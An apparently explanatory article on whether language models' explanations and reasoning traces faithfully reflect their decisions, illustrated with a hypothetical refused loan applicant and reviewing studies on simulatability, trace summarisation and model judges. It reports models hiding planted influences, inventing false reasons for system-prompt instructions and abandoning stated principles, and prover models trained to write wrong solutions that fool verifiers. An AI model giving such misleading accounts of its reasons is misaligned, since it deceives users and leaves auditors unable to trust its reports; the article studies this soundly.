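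That example is less sinister than it looks. The instructions told R1 that its reasoning was private and that users couldn't see it without permission, so R1 was partly following instructions when it kept the reason private. The extreme insertions are also abusive, and developers train models not to repeat abuse to users. The plausible insertions are a fairer test, and with those Qwen3-235B disclosed the real reason most of the time. It's also not entirely clear what the rates measure, because the paper describes the question as a follow-up to lists that had changed, but also reports asking it after all 30,000. If so, R1 sometimes had to explain why it had left out an item that was in its list, which would lower its disclosure rate. Even so, Qwen3-8B disclosed a harmless reason only 14 percent of the time, though it almost always acted on that reason.

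Hao and colleagues also looked at activity inside Qwen3-8B while it gave false explanations. The activity correlated more strongly with a pattern associated with pleasing the user (up to 0.56) than with one associated with dishonesty (up to 0.41). To link either pattern to false explanations, one would also need to know how strongly it appears in truthful ones.

The most relevant result for a bank comes from a single case study that varied where an instruction appeared. When the user told R1 to leave Abraham Lincoln off a list of presidents, R1 replied that the user had asked for this. When the same instruction was in the system prompt, where a company puts its standing instructions to a model, R1 left Lincoln out and gave the user an invented historical reason. A bank might use the system prompt to tell its model to be strict with people who have changed jobs recently. If Dana then asked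 the model why it refused her, she might get a reason that has nothing to do with that instruction.

### Predicting the next decision

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Researchers call this property simulatability.

A model might refuse Dana's application and explain that her debts are high and her job is recent. An observer then guesses what the model would do with an applicant who has the same debts but has been in the same job for ten years. The observer might expect another refusal without the explanation, but think approval more likely after reading it. Running the model on the second applicant shows which guess was right.

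Mayne and colleagues did this with 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Six datasets contain records of people, from which the models had to predict, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would leave or whether someone earned over $50,000. The seventh consists of moral dilemmas about who should die in a road accident. The two records in a pair differed in at most two features, and both came from the data, which avoids unrealistic combinations of features. The study tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Five language models acted as observers, and each predicted the answer once without the explanation and once with it.

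The measure is called normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{with}}$ is the observers' accuracy with the explanation and $A_{\text{without}}$ is their accuracy without it. If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. The observers get 21 of every 100 predictions wrong instead of 30, so the explanations have removed 30 percent of the errors. A gain of 1 means that observers with the explanation are always right, and a negative gain means that the explanations made their predictions worse.

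All 18 models had positive scores, from 11.0 percent for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5 percent for Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5.2's explanations raised prediction accuracy from 72.5 to 82.1 percent, which removed 34.7 percent of the errors. Explanations with no connection to how the models decide wouldn't improve predictions so consistently.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanations help more than another model's. They replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which suggests that a model has some access to its own reasons that an outsider lacks. This advantage can't come only from rereading the reasoning trace, because it also appeared in the Gemma models, which don't write one. A language model that explains another model's credit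 score lacks this access, and can make cruder mistakes, such as presenting a factor that counted against the applicant as one that helped.

In the same comparison, however, only a small part of the benefit came from the model's knowledge of itself. The gain for the GPT-5 models was 35.9 percent with their own explanations and 31.7 percent with an outsider's, so most of it came from having a reasonable account of the case.

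How much explanations help also depends on the observer. The strongest observer, Gemini 3 Flash, improved from 79.4 to 84.2 percent, closing about 23 percent of the gap to a perfect score. The weakest, Qwen3-32B, improved from 65.0 to 76.9 percent, closing about 34 percent of the gap. Without explanations, observers too often expected the answer to change when a detail changed, and explanations roughly halved that error in the weaker observers.

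### Explanations that mislead everyone

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five observers had it and still predicted wrongly. Such explanations made up about 15 percent of the total for the weakest model and 6 to 9 percent for the larger commercial ones. The explanations may not have caused all of these errors, since the observers might have failed without them, and models sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs. In tests on two models, though, this inconsistency accounted for only a minority of the unfaithfulness.

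The reason a model gives for a decision may not be the real one. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue straight, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It chose to let the car continue, and explained that with equal numbers on both sides it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, which again killed the men. It abandoned its stated principle when following it would have killed the women, so that principle is very unlikely to explain its first choice. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

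The gain also varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8 percent on predicting diabetes and 6.0 percent on the moral dilemmas. One model, Gemma 3 12B, scored −30.4 percent on the dilemmas, which means an observer would have predicted its choices better without its explanations.

It is unclear whether lending is more like diabetes or the dilemmas. A credit file resembles a medical record in form, with a handful of features and a yes-or-no outcome. The study also offers some reassurance about discrimination. When the models predicted income, misleading explanations were no more common in pairs where sex, race or age differed. They were more common where education or occupation differed, which suggests that models struggle to describe complicated judgements and aren't simply covering up prejudice. But none of the datasets concerned loan approvals, and a bank has reasons to avoid mentioning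 certain factors that don't apply in a quiz about heart disease.

### What 135 words can do

In an appendix to the study, Mayne and colleagues compared the explanations that the Qwen 3 models wrote for users with the same models' raw traces. The explanations gave consistently higher gains, although they averaged 135 words and the traces averaged 722.

So a short text can be more useful than a long one for predicting what a model will do. Mayne and colleagues suggest this is because the model is asked for the important features only when it writes its explanation, and because an observer may struggle to find what matters in a long trace. In the same study, explanations from each of eight commercial models were no more helpful to an observer when they followed longer reasoning, and if anything slightly less helpful.

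The comparison doesn't show that cutting a trace to 135 words makes it more faithful, because the two texts differed in purpose as well as length, and neither was a shortened version of the other. A test of brevity would have to compare long and short versions of the same explanation. The result also doesn't extend to a two-sentence refusal letter, which may name only one factor, while a 135-word explanation has space for four or five and how they interact.

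The tasks were also simple, with only two possible outcomes each, so an observer would be right half the time by guessing. An explanation that helps someone choose between "approve" and "refuse" may still be no use to Dana if she wants to know how large a mortgage the bank would accept.

The observers were also language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test on general-knowledge questions with both models and people. For the model observers, post-hoc explanations worked about as well as step-by-step reasoning. Post-hoc explanations raised a weaker observer's accuracy by 31.5 percentage points, and step-by-step reasoning raised it by 30.2. For a stronger observer, the gains were 15.6 and 14.9 points. The 28 human participants improved only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. The study was small and used older models' explanations,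 but a bank shouldn't assume that a text which helps a language model predict decisions will help its customers as much.

### How both results can be true

The pessimistic and optimistic experiments are compatible, because an explanation can leave out a factor that matters and still be right about most of the others. A hint test starts from cases where one known factor changed the answer, and checks whether the model's text mentions that factor. Mayne and colleagues take ordinary cases and measure whether the text improves predictions on average.

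Suppose the model at Dana's bank weighs debts, time in the job and postcode, but its explanations mention only the first two. In a test on 100 applicants similar to Dana, observers predict 70 of the model's decisions correctly without the explanations and 79 with them. Errors fall from 30 to 21, a gain of 0.30, which is close to what the best models achieved. The 21 remaining errors could include every applicant whose postcode decided the case, so the explanations could score this well without ever mentioning postcode.

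The experiments also examined different kinds of text. Anthropic looked for hints in the trace, Hao and colleagues questioned models after their answers, and Mayne and colleagues mostly tested the explanations that models give users with their answers. A bank that bases its explanations on one of these can't rely on results for the others.

Mayne and colleagues also object that hint tests depend on models falling for tricks, which newer models do less often. They quote Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which said the company had no workable test of faithfulness left. The problem is real, but some hints still work. In the tests OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra, a patient's stated opinion still shifted the model's answers to health questions. A model that resists hints from professors may also still respond to a postcode, which is an ordinary part of the file rather than a trick.

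The average gain is a sensible measure for the developer, who wants to know whether explanations are broadly informative, and it continues to work as models improve. Dana and the auditor need something stricter. If an auditor suspects that the bank penalises certain neighbourhoods, it doesn't help to learn that the bank's explanations predict refusals for debt well. Mayne and colleagues accept that their measure describes the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. They also leave open whether explanations that are faithful when a model has no incentive to mislead would stay faithful when it has one.

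*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) applies the stricter kind of test to lending. A language model acts as a loan officer and approves or rejects applications from a synthetic set of 2,500. The method varies factors in the applications, checks statistically whether the decisions shift, and discards any factor mentioned in the model's reasoning. This leaves a list of factors that influence decisions without appearing in the trace. The tester doesn't have to plant a hint, because the applications already contain the factors under suspicion. If postcode were on that list for the model at Dana's bank, no method of condensing the traces would put it in her letter. The bank would have to add it from the test results or stop the model from using it.

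## How can a long trace be condensed?

A shortened trace still lacks any factor the model never wrote down, and shortening can easily remove others. Which ones it removes depends on the method. A bank could have a second model summarise the whole trace, or cut the trace into segments and keep the outcome of each. It could also test which steps change the decision and report only those, or ignore the trace and have a model write an explanation from the application and the decision.

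Suppose the model at Dana's bank wrote these ten steps before it recommended refusal:

1. Salary 4,000 a month. Mortgage 1,350 plus car loan 450 makes 1,800.
2. Latest payslip has a 500 bonus, so income is 4,500.
3. 1,800 / 4,500 = 40%. Within the guideline.
4. Wait, the bonus is on one payslip only. Leave it out.
5. 1,800 / 4,000 = 45%. Over the 40.
6. Could the bonus be a new monthly payment? Can't tell from the file. Moving on.
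7. Exceptions are possible if the rest of the file is good.
8. No missed payments, which helps. Only 14 months in the job, which doesn't.
9. Check: 0.45 × 4,000 = 1,800. Correct.
10. No exception. Refuse.

Step 6 includes a doubt about whether Dana will now get the bonus every month, but the trace doesn't pursue it. If she will, her debt payments come to 40 percent of her income and she meets the guideline.

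### Summarising the whole trace

The simplest method is to give a second model the whole trace, an instruction and a length limit. *Conscious Data Contribution via Community-Driven Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2025), for example, uses a prompt for rewriting a trace as a "concise, high-level rationale" of at most 280 characters. This costs little. Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, had a small model rewrite 59,000 traces for at most $26.74, less than a twentieth of a cent each.

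With a limit of 40 words, a summary of Dana's trace might read:

> Debt payments of €1,800 would take 45% of the applicant's €4,000 income, above the 40% guideline. She has no missed payments but only 14 months in her job, so there are no grounds for an exception.

Every statement in this summary matches the trace. It includes the main calculation and even the fact in Dana's favour, but it omits the bonus and therefore the doubt that the bonus raised.

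A different instruction might have kept the doubt. Arabzadeh and colleagues tried three. The first turns a trace into clean steps without detours, which would probably delete the bonus from Dana's trace. The second keeps only the central idea. The third lists likely mistakes and how to avoid them, and would have the best chance of keeping step 6. They wrote these instructions to help other models solve new problems, so we can't tell from their results which version people would find most useful. *GenMem* (2026), which summarises the work of AI agents, uses a stricter prompt. It forbids invented evidence and requires a list of the steps that most affected the answer. It also requires notes on any weak evidence, where step 6 would fit.

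Having the summariser list the main claims and their evidence before it writes also helps slightly. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human summaries beat those of five models on faithfulness to the source document 68 percent of the time, and 65 percent of the time when the models listed claims first.

### Steps near the conclusion

A summariser may pick the wrong steps even when the reasoning it receives is complete and correct. *ProofTeller* (Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 150 proofs about cell biology, recipes and drones. The proofs came from automated reasoning programs, which guarantee that each step follows logically. Nine language models and two graduate students had to choose up to three key steps in a proof, summarise it and write a short message for a particular reader, such as a drone pilot.

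The researchers measured how far each chosen step was from the conclusion, on a scale where the conclusion is 0 and the facts farthest from it are 1. The students' choices averaged about 0.4, and at least 0.5 for the drone proofs. Most models chose steps much closer to the conclusion, and no model's choices were spread as widely over the proof as the students' were.

When one drone lost a propeller, the human-written message warned the pilot that the propeller had detached and the drone was unbalanced. SmolLM3-3B, a small model, instead generated a message that a drone damage warning had triggered warning level 5, which doesn't tell the pilot what broke. A summary of Dana's trace could have the same fault if it stated only that she exceeded the guideline and didn't qualify for an exception.

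Five people rated messages written by the students and by four of the models. The students' messages scored 4.59 for appropriateness, and the models' messages scored between 3.54 and 3.89. An expert then rated messages for 20 drone cases in which a model had chosen steps near the conclusion. Three models scored between 2.5 and 3.8 out of 5, while Mistral scored at least 4.1. Jobanputra and colleagues attribute the low scores to unhelpful technical details and missing causes.

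The evidence for the models' preference is stronger than the evidence for its effect on readers. Only one expert rated the 20 cases, and there was no matching set of messages based on better steps for comparison. It's also unclear how far the preference carries over to reasoning traces. The drone proof printed in the paper starts with the conclusion and works backwards, so the models may have favoured whatever they read first, but in a trace like Dana's the conclusion comes last.

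### Cutting the trace into segments

A developer can split the trace into segments and reduce each to its outcome, rather than summarize the whole trace at once. In *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) split the trace wherever the model writes something like "Wait" or "Hmm". For each segment, a second model receives the original question, the segment and a little of the text before it, then writes the main conclusion in a sentence or two without adding facts.

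Dana's trace has one such word, at the start of step 4, so this method would produce two outcomes. The first would be that her debt payments are 40 percent of income and within the guideline. The second would be that they are 45 percent and the bank should refuse. The method would keep a result that the model discarded, and it would probably lose the doubt in step 6, which is in the middle of a segment.

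Better cuts take more work. Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, first asked a leading model to divide whole traces into segments, which failed. They then had a model score each gap between sentences from 0, for the middle of a thought, to 3, for a major change of direction. A program chooses the cuts that maximise

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{b} s_b - 0.5\,\frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

where $K$ is the number of segments, $s_b$ is the score of each chosen gap, and $\sigma/\mu$ is the spread of the segment lengths relative to their average. The first part of the formula favours natural breaks, and the second discourages a mixture of very long and very short segments.

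The quality of a summary also depends on how much of the trace the summariser is given. In *ZoomR* (2026), a model summarises each paragraph without access to the others. If step 4 were split so that "Leave it out" stood alone, such a summariser would have no way to identify what the model had left out. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) argues that sentence boundaries often don't match logical steps, and has the model mark the end of each thought as it writes.

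Most of these systems exist to save memory while a model reasons, and their output can be far too long for a customer. Kontonis and colleagues reduced an average trace from about 10,900 tokens to 1,850, which is still several pages. Their tests also suggest that the summaries leave out useful information. A model normally writes each summary with the full segment in view, and its internal state keeps some information that the words don't contain. When the researchers removed that information, accuracy on a mathematics competition fell by 15 percentage points, so a person who reads only the summaries is probably missing something too.

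### Finding the steps that change the answer

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, identify important steps by experiment. They stop a trace just before a sentence and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times. They do the same from just after the sentence. From the first set, they keep only the continuations in which the model replaced the sentence with one that has a different meaning. The sentence is important if the two sets lead to different answers:

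$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_i \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_i)\,\big]$$

Here $p(A_i)$ is the distribution of final answers with the original sentence $S_i$, and the other term is the distribution when a different sentence $T_i$ replaces $S_i$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero if they are identical.

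Invented results for four of Dana's steps might look like this:

| Step | Refusals with the step | Refusals with a different step | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Leave out the bonus | 86% | 30% | 0.81 |
| 5. Calculate 45% | 86% | 86% | 0.00 |
| 6. Drop the doubt | 90% | 70% | 0.15 |
| 8. Weigh payment record and job | 95% | 60% | 0.56 |

For step 4, the calculation is 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.86) + 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.14) = 0.81. If the bank reported the two most important steps, it would explain that the model left out a bonus because it appeared on only one payslip, and that the applicant had never missed a payment but had been in her job for only 14 months.

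This explanation includes the choice that determined the decision, which the 40-word summary omitted. But it leaves out the 45 percent. Step 5 has no importance because once the model has excluded the bonus, it will calculate 45 percent whatever it writes next. The loan officer would know what to investigate, but Dana might not realise that her debts were the problem. The explanation would include the doubt only if it had room for a third step.

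Bogdan and colleagues found a similar pattern in real traces. Sentences that make a plan or reconsider an earlier step mattered most, while calculations mattered less. In one trace, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first got 20 by counting four binary digits for each of the five 6s. In sentence 13 it decided to convert the number properly, which led to the correct answer, 19. Accuracy rose sharply from that sentence on. An older test, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer at once, doesn't show that sentence 13 matters, because the model hasn't yet done the conversion.

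The main evidence comes from only 20 traces by one fairly small model on ten mathematics problems, though the researchers also applied their methods to other reasoning models. They compared their resampling results with two methods that use the model's internal workings. One measures which sentences the model attends to most, and the other hides a sentence from everything that follows. Both correlated only weakly with the resampling results, at about 0.2.

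Resampling can also miss a reason when there are several. If Dana's debts and her short time in the job were each enough for a refusal, changing either one would leave the answer the same, and both could score close to zero. Resampling also takes a lot of computation. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence in one of that length would take more than 14,000 continuations. And the bank would need a model it can restart mid-trace, which usually means one with downloadable weights.

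### Writing an explanation without the trace

The last method gives a model only Dana's application and the word "refuse", and has it write a post-hoc explanation. It might produce this:

> Even with the bonus on her latest payslip, the applicant's debt payments would take 40% of income, which leaves no margin. She has also been in her job for only 14 months.

The figures are correct and the reasoning is plausible, but the bank's model reasoned differently. It excluded the bonus and refused at 45 percent. The mistake could harm Dana because she would conclude that proving the bonus is regular won't help, when it would bring her within the guideline. The method keeps whatever the application supports but loses how the model used that information, including its uncertainty.

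This method is still the only one of the four available when the model writes no trace. In the 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations by an outside model that had given the same answer were nearly as useful for predicting decisions as the model's own. But a bank that uses such an explanation should label it as a reconstruction. Similarly, when the record contains only a final answer, the *GenMem* prompt requires the summariser to mark it as low-evidence and not pretend to have seen a procedure.

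### Training a model to write for its readers

Developers can also train the reasoning model itself to write a clear text after its trace, as DeepSeek did with R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) calls this text the "final summary", although it also contains the answer.

DeepSeek collected pairs of replies to the same question and had another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, judge each pair four times, with the replies in random order. It kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and used them to train a reward model, a program that scores replies for helpfulness. The program scored only the final summary in R1's replies, because DeepSeek wanted the summary to be useful to readers while interfering as little as possible with the reasoning. Scoring only the summary limits the danger that a model will learn to write traces that look good and reveal less.

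DeepSeek put some limits on the reasoning itself. It checked the trace as well as the summary for harmful content. It also rewarded traces for staying in one language, although this slightly reduced performance, and removed traces with mixed languages or long paragraphs from one set of training examples.

The helpfulness reward doesn't require the summary to match the trace. In one of DeepSeek's training examples, the model solves a mathematics problem, writes that the result "seems too simplified" and rechecks its steps. The written solution omits this doubt, which is reasonable because the check succeeded. A model trained on such examples might also omit the doubt about Dana's bonus, even though her trace never resolves it. R1 did better than most models in Young's keyword comparison of traces and answers. Its traces mentioned planted hints 95.5 percent of the time and its answers 72.5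 percent. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a later model from the same company, the figures were 97.8 and 5.3 percent, so it's hard to tell what the reward contributed.

OpenAI had earlier tried to train a model whose solutions are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large model, the prover, solved school mathematics problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged whether the solutions were correct. The prover earned rewards in a helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in another role for wrong solutions that fooled it. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution. Over repeated rounds of this training, people given 45 seconds per solution became better at judging the helpful prover's work. But the prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, a loss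 of accuracy known as the legibility tax.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by separating the reasoning from the text that people check. Kim and Lee (2026) did this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* by training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions. Accuracy was 56.9 percent after rewriting, down from 57.0 percent. But they call a rewritten solution "faithful" if it reaches the same answer as the original, and they didn't test whether people found it easier to check. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) describes a method that works on the trace itself, rewarding a model when other models can continue its unfinished trace to an answer. The paper reports gains in both accuracy and faithfulness.

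Prover-verifier games are hard to apply to Dana's case because they require problems with known answers, and there is no known correct answer to whether a bank should have lent to someone. They also reward a convincing argument for the right answer, which may not be the reasoning the model used to reach it.

### Checking a summary against its trace

A person or another model can check a summary against the trace in both directions. To check from the summary to the trace, they split the summary into single claims and look for the step that supports each one. Dana's 40-word summary passes, but the explanation written without the trace fails because the model rejected the 40 percent figure in steps 4 and 5. This check catches invented claims, but on its own it encourages omissions, since the easiest way to pass is to claim less.

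Going from the trace to the summary, the checker lists every doubt, discarded alternative and fact that favours the other decision. For each one missing from the summary, the checker asks whether it could change the outcome. Step 9 only repeats a calculation, so leaving it out does no harm. Step 6 could turn a refusal into an approval, so the summary needs it:

> Debt payments would take 45% of income, above the 40% guideline, and the applicant's job is only 14 months old. The 45% figure leaves out a €500 bonus on one payslip. If the bonus is monthly, the figure is 40%.

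This version is also under 40 words, but it omits Dana's clean payment record to make room for the doubt about the bonus. A loan officer can find the payment record elsewhere in the file, whereas the doubt appears only in the trace.

Kontonis and colleagues automated a similar check. A model scored each segment summary out of 10 and listed what was missing, such as a formula, and the summariser tried again. The share of summaries reaching the pass mark of 8 rose from 28 percent on the first draft to 92 percent after up to two rounds of checking. The same judge gave the feedback and the final score, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the summaries to that judge's criteria. The judge checked mainly for formulas, numbers and methods, so a bank would have to add unresolved doubts to the list.

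Neither check shows that a step in the trace affected the decision. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) studied nine models with downloadable weights and found that they often kept writing reasoning after they had settled on an answer. If the bank's model had settled on refusal at step 5, its later remarks about Dana's job would not have affected the decision, but a summary that repeated them would still pass both checks. To test whether those remarks mattered, the bank would have to resample step 8, or change her 14 months to ten years and run the model again.

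## How are the quality and tone of an explanation measured?

A summary can match its trace at every point and still confuse or offend the reader. Researchers check for this by asking people to rate explanations, having a language model grade them, or applying formulas that count words and syllables. None of these methods tests whether an explanation is faithful.

### Asking readers

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, developed the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which researchers still use, for instance in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025). They define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Users say, from 1 to 5, how far they agree that the explanation:

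- is one they understand
- is satisfying
- has enough detail
- seems complete
- tells them how to use the system
- is useful to their goals
- shows how accurate the system is
- lets them judge when to trust the system and when not to

The researchers dropped a ninth statement, about irrelevant details, from the draft because many of the 35 specialists who reviewed it found the statement confusing. Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30. Eight statements can't add up to more than 40, so this test probably used all nine. The gap is large but only marginally significant because the group was so small. The bad explanations also contained plain errors, so it's unclear whether the scale could distinguish between two competent refusal letters.

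The scale suits a loan officer better than Dana, who doesn't operate the bank's software and doesn't need an explanation of how to use it. On a companion scale for trust, people rate how predictable and reliable the tool is. That scale is designed for people who have used the tool for some time, but Dana has received only one letter from it.

In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) recruited 110 people online to read mortgage applications, each with two versions of the message to the applicant. The participants rated the messages on qualities relevant to an applicant: clarity, politeness, fairness, actionability, reasonableness, trustworthiness and satisfaction. Actionability means that the next steps are concrete and doable, so "Reduce your debts" should score lower than "Clear your car loan, which would bring your debt payments down to 34% of income".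 However, the raters had to imagine being the applicant and had no mortgage at stake. The two messages also came from different models, which could reach different decisions on the same application, so a low fairness rating may reflect the decision rather than the wording.

Readers can also be satisfied with an explanation that tells them nothing useful. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people practised choosing the best age to claim a US state pension. All of them saw the right answers, but some also got an empty explanation and others a useful one. If the right answer was 70, the empty explanation was that claiming at 70 would pay the most in the long run. The useful one was that the person claiming would live a long time, so it was worth waiting for larger monthly payments. On a later test without help, people who had read useful explanations were wrong by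 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for those who had read empty ones and 2.87 for those who had read none. But the two groups given explanations were equally satisfied with the software. A letter telling Dana that her application "did not meet our lending criteria" is empty in the same way, and a satisfaction survey might not reveal it.

### Explingo: one model writes, another grades

A bank that sends thousands of letters can't have people rate each one. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built at MIT that writes explanations and grades them automatically. The system starts from a feature attribution, such as the one for the score of 37 out of 100 that the bank gave Dana.

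The Narrator, the component that writes the explanations, gives GPT-4o a sentence on what the prediction is about and a list of inputs, each with its value and its contribution to the prediction. Dana's list would begin with debt payments, which have a value of 45 percent of income and a contribution of −30. The user also supplies three to five sample explanations in the style they want, because writing samples is easier than describing a style.

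The component that grades, the Grader, also uses GPT-4o. It compares the finished text with the list and the samples.

| Measure | Marks | What earns full marks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 or 1 | Every value, contribution and direction in the text matches the list | 4 |
| Completeness | 0 to 2 | The text includes every input, its value and its direction | 2 |
| Fluency | 0 to 4 | The style matches the samples | 1 |
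| Conciseness | 0 to 4 | The text is within a word limit | 1 |

GPT-4o marks each text five times for accuracy, completeness and fluency, and the system takes the average. Conciseness needs no language model. If the user allows $m$ words for each of $n$ inputs, a text of up to $nm$ words gets 4, a text of twice that length or more gets 0, and a text of $L$ words in between gets

$$4\left(2 - \frac{L}{nm}\right)$$

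With 10 words for each of Dana's three inputs, the limit is 30 words. A 45-word explanation would score 4 × (2 − 1.5) = 2 points. The weights make each measure worth up to 4 points, for a total of 16.

Zytek and colleagues labelled 50 texts for accuracy and 50 for completeness, then revised the Grader's instructions until it agreed with 96 percent of their labels in each set. That figure is probably too high, because they measured agreement on the same texts they had used to revise the instructions.

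They then generated 2,197 explanations of predictions about house prices, students' results, poisonous mushrooms and malware in PDF files. Generating and grading all of them cost $8.44. The averages below show how the samples affected the scores.

| Samples given to the Narrator | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 | 11.32 |
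| 1 by a person | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 | 14.17 |
| 5 by a person | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 | 13.71 |
| 1 by a person, 3 by the model | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 | 15.03 |

Samples made the explanations shorter and closer to the desired style, but less accurate. The mixture in the last row got the highest total. Its model-written samples were included only if the Grader gave them perfect or nearly perfect marks, so the Grader helped choose the samples and then marked the results. The paper also gives separate scores for its nine sets of samples in the two best mixtures, and these average only 14.4, so it's uncertain which mixture was best.

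Some of the lost accuracy may be due to grading errors. One set of samples used phrases like "the larger file size", and every explanation in that style got 0 for accuracy in the two best mixtures. The Grader had no information about the size of other files, so it may have treated "larger" as an error. It also failed a correct explanation of why a mushroom was likely to be poisonous. A bank that wrote "your debts are higher than most applicants'" could have the same problem unless it gave the Grader figures for other applicants.

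The total can also hide a serious fault. An explanation that got Dana's debts wrong but was otherwise perfect would score 12, more than the average for the accurate but wordy explanations in the top row. In MIT's *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language* (2024), Zytek suggests giving accuracy and completeness much more weight when the stakes are high. Rejecting inaccurate explanations outright and comparing the style of the rest would be safer still. Similarly, Zytek and colleagues propose showing the user a chart of the attribution instead when an explanation scores below a set minimum. A chart wouldn't help Dana much, so a bank would need a person to rewrite the rejected letters.

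Accuracy here means only that the text matches the attribution, which may itself misrepresent the model. Zytek and colleagues did not test whether the explanations help anyone make a decision, leaving that to later work.

### Do model judges agree with people?

A language model that grades text, like the one in the Grader, is often called a model judge. *XAI-Arena* (2026) proposes a model judge for explanations. It reports that earlier studies found moderate to strong agreement between model judges and people on tasks such as summarisation, but had not focused on explanations of model decisions. Results for explanations are mixed, partly because people often disagree about how good an explanation is.

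Judges seem to do best when the question is specific. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), a model judge and 12 people assessed 24 explanations of software failures. The model and the people largely agreed on whether an explanation identified the cause and told the reader what to do. They agreed less on whether it was brief enough, but the people also disagreed with each other about that.

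Broader qualities, such as coherence and trustworthiness, are harder to measure. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) compared three judges with a user study of self-explanations and found no significant correlation. The highest correlation, about 0.5 for coherence, could have been significant in a larger sample. On trustworthiness, two judges agreed closely, at 0.86, but the third's scores were unrelated to either's. A bank could therefore make its letters look more or less trustworthy by changing the judge.

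In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), model judges assessed the passages that a program had picked out to explain its predictions about human rights cases. The judges' agreement with a legal expert was at best "fair" (0.2 to 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and this estimate is unreliable because it comes from only 30 documents. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a broader test of model judges on 1,994 items, found 27 models that agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, or slightly more consistently. But the people in that test agreed with each other at 0.80, so the models had a clear human view to match.

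When experts and a model judge disagree, the experts may be wrong. In *BriefMe* (2025), a benchmark for legal writing, one author reviewed the scores that experts and a model judge had given to summaries of legal arguments. The author rated the fairness of those scores on a 5-point scale, giving the model's an average of 4.6 and the experts' between 2.4 and 4.2. This is the opinion of one person who helped create the benchmark, but it is a reason not to treat every human rating as correct.

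Model judges also have biases. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) lists a tendency to favour answers for their position, for their length, or for coming from a model in the judge's own family. The last could affect Explingo, where GPT-4o grades GPT-4o's output. The paper also cites evidence that judges match people on broad qualities but are weaker at checking numbers. A bank can check the numbers with an ordinary program, which will reliably detect an error such as a letter giving Dana's debt payments as 54 percent of income instead of 45.

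*From XAI to Stories* (2026) had language models explain predictions with a SHAP attribution, with one from a similar method called LIME, or with no attribution. A model judge gave the explanations average scores of 4.28, 4.28 and 4.24. Only the score for relevance to experts improved significantly with an attribution, and even the accuracy scores were almost the same. This is worrying because a model with no attribution has much less information about how the prediction came about. Scores like these probably measure mostly how plausible an explanation is.

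### Readability

The Flesch–Kincaid grade estimates how many years of US schooling a reader needs:

$$0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

Here are two one-sentence refusals the bank could send to Dana:

> We cannot approve your application because your debt payments would consume a larger proportion of income than our guideline permits.

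> We refused your application because your debts would take too much income.

The longer one has 20 words and 34 syllables, or 1.7 syllables per word. Its grade is 7.8 + 20.06 − 15.59 = 12.3, about the last year of high school. The shorter one has 12 words and 18 syllables, or 1.5 per word. Its grade is 4.68 + 17.7 − 15.59 = 6.8, so a twelve-year-old should be able to read it. Cheng and colleagues aimed for grade 8 or below in letters to applicants, and only the shorter one would meet that target. But it leaves out the fact that the bank has a guideline, which Dana would need to know before asking for an exception.

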